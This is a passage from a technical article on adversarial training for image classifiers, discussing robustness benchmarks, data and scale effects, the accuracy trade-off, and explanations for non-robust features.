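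Bunzel reports 75.28% accuracy under attack for the most robust CIFAR-10 network, while Croce and colleagues list the same network at 73.10%. The network uses MeanSparse, a method that suppresses small variations in the internal features of a network that has already been trained. Croce and colleagues aim to show the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved, and *MeanSparse* (2024) describes an attack tailored to the method that lowers accuracy more than a standard one does. A stronger attack therefore probably accounts for the difference.

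Reznik and colleagues measured 62.3% on ImageNet for a robust Swin-L. That network was already on the leaderboard, where no Swin-L scores above 59.68%, so the higher figure probably comes from a different choice of test images.

### Robustness to changes in new images

Adversarial training works much better on the images used in training than on new ones. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 test set was close to 100% when the training data included the test images and about 42% when it didn't.

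Most test images are at least 0.22 away in the ℓ∞ norm from every training image of their own class, about seven times the largest change allowed in training, so the altered copies do not come near them. Together, the regions these copies can occupy around all 50,000 training images fill at most one part in 10³⁶⁸⁹ of the cube of possible images. The network has to learn from the altered copies which changes are harmless around photographs it has never seen.

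Learning to classify altered images correctly takes more data than ordinary classification. Suppose an example has 3,072 features, each with a mean of 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and a standard deviation of 5. A learner with a single labelled example can use its features as weights, reversing the signs if it belongs to the second class. This classifier labels about 98% of new examples correctly, but its accuracy falls to about 1% if an attacker can change every feature by 0.5. Most of each weight is noise, which largely cancels out across the features of an unaltered example. The attacker moves every feature against its weight, so the noise adds up instead. Averaging ten labelled examples to get the weights gives nearly 100% accuracy without an attack and about 93% with one.

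Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robustness can require many more training examples than ordinary accuracy, whatever the learning method. For some data, one example can be enough for ordinary accuracy, while the number needed for robustness grows roughly as the square root of the data's dimension.

Additional training images have brought large gains. The next table compares four versions of WideResNet-70-16, a network with 267 million weights, using figures from the CIFAR-10 tables of Croce and colleagues.

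| Images added to the training set | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under attack, ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None (2020) | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Photographs (2020) | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Generated images (2021) | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Images from a better generator (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The first two rows come from the same study, so they are the fairest comparison. The later networks also benefited from other changes to the training method.

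Gowal and colleagues trained the network in the third row using generated images. They had trained the generator only on the original training images, so people had not labelled any new pictures. The original photographs must therefore have contained information about robust classification that earlier training methods did not use.

Network size also affects accuracy under attack. Trained with the same generated images, Gowal and colleagues' 18-layer network was 58.50% accurate under attack, and their much larger WideResNet-70-16 was 66.10% accurate.

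Collecting more photographs helps much less. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares networks trained on datasets of very different sizes. Ten times as much data lowered the success rate of attacks by about 3.2% on average, and a network ten times as large lowered it by about 13.4%. Some networks trained on carefully selected images resisted attacks better than others trained on far more images. The attacks did not use the networks' gradients, so these percentages are not comparable with the scores in the tables.

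### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Robust networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 184 of them with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The robust networks were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half the comparisons used a similar design because no figure for the exact one was available. Among exact matches, the gap on CIFAR-100 was 14.0 points.

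Bunzel also compares robust networks with the best ordinary network of any kind and finds gaps of 12 points on CIFAR-10 and almost 18 on ImageNet. These larger figures matter to someone choosing a classifier, but they overstate the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the best ordinary networks also have better designs and in some cases much more training data.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images by an amount that varies between networks. An ordinary ResNet-50 labels 76.52% of ImageNet test images correctly, while the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in Croce and colleagues' tables labels 64.02% correctly. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 is 94.78% accurate. The same design with adversarial training and generated images is 92.44% accurate on unaltered images and 67.31% accurate under attack.

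The loss of accuracy on unaltered images evidently depends on the amount of training data. In the table for WideResNet-70-16, accuracy on unaltered images rose by 8 points between the first row and the last, while accuracy under attack rose by 13.5. Both should not have risen so much if the two goals were in direct conflict on these photographs, as they are in the construction by Tsipras and colleagues. For the smaller ℓ2 budget, the most robust network is even slightly more accurate on unaltered images than the ordinary WideResNet-28-10, although the robust network is larger and was trained on far more images.

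Combining networks can avoid part of the remaining loss of accuracy on unaltered images. MixedNUTS, a classifier from 2024, mixes the outputs of a robust network with those of an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, it is 95.19% accurate on unaltered images and 69.71% accurate under attack. That is 1.5 points higher than the leading robust network on unaltered images and 4 points lower under attack.

### Changes that training did not include

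Adversarial training provides labels only for altered images within its budget, and robustness within one budget is weak evidence of robustness to other changes. Suppose every pixel value is 0.2 in pictures of one class and 0.8 in pictures of the other. One classifier uses a single pixel value and another uses the average of all 3,072, both with a threshold of 0.5. Both withstand any ℓ∞ change smaller than 0.3. In the ℓ2 norm, however, the boundary is 16.6 away for the averaging classifier and only 0.3 away for the single-pixel one. Training against ℓ∞ changes up to 0.3 gives no reason to prefer the averaging classifier.

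*Auto-ART* (2026) applies attacks in three norms to ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench and argues that this reveals failures which the ℓ∞ score hides.

Adversarially trained networks can also do badly on ordinary disturbances. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network correctly labelled 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks correctly labelled 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog changes many pixel values by far more than 8 steps, so it lies well outside the range that training covered. This example is extreme, since adversarial training helps on average across the benchmark's full set of disturbances, which also includes noise and blur.

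*The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that further training on adversarial examples helped ResNet50 networks handle structural changes but not colour changes.

### How much more scale would help

Adversarial training improves with larger networks and more images, so it might eventually close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far this could go. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images, and fitted the loss with a formula of this form:

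L = A/N^a + B(1 + F)^b/D^c + E(1 + F)^e

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. F is the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones, with 0 for a perfect match. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. A larger network shrinks the first term, and more images shrink the second. The third term falls only if the images become more realistic, and it never falls below E.

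The quality of the generated images also affects how best to divide computing power between a larger network and more images. With a good generator, the best use of ten times as much computing power is to train a network about 3.6 times as large on about 2.7 times as many images. With the worst generator tested, a larger share should go to the network, because more poor images help little.

Using these results, Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous best network with 20% less training computation. They then trained the network that still led the CIFAR-10 table in May 2026, using 300 million generated images and more than 10^21 arithmetic operations.

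Their formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, about the level they estimated for people, even with perfect images and unlimited computing power. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 operations, about a billion times as many as their best network needed. That would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors used for AI in 2024.

An extrapolation over nine powers of ten is very uncertain, and it assumes that the training method and the type of network stay the same. Its more immediate prediction, that further gains from scale will be slow and require much more compute, fits the record so far. In the two years after Bartoldson and colleagues' result, no network in the tables overtook it. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, a second study of this kind, notes that the best networks are often very large and come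 from industrial laboratories.

### Missing labels or weak features

Adversarial training is the main test of the explanation, and the results support it. With the same network design, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rises from 0% to 67% when training includes altered images and generated ones. So neither the design nor the photographs force the boundary to lie so close to nearly every image that a change within the attack's size limit can cross it. In the linear case, adversarial training works because the altered examples produce gradients for weights that the original examples leave unchanged.

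However, this result could have a cause other than missing labels. Ilyas and colleagues would predict the same improvement because an attacker can reverse non-robust features, so these features no longer help a network lower its loss during adversarial training. Their experiment supports this explanation, since ordinary training on images without most of these features also made a network much more robust, even though the space around the images had no labels.

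The two explanations overlap. In ordinary photographs, a weak pattern predicts the class, but no labeled example combines that pattern with a visible object from a different class. Adversarial training adds such examples. Training with random noise also adds labeled examples close to each image, but the noise almost never creates this conflict, which would explain why it achieves so little.

Adversarial training already provides labels for images close to the training images, so missing labels there are a weaker explanation for the poor results on new images. A network can learn to ignore a misleading pattern in its training images and still respond to a similar pattern in a new image. Training on more images, including generated ones that people never labelled, reduces these errors, so the remaining weakness lies at least partly in how the network generalises from the labels it has.
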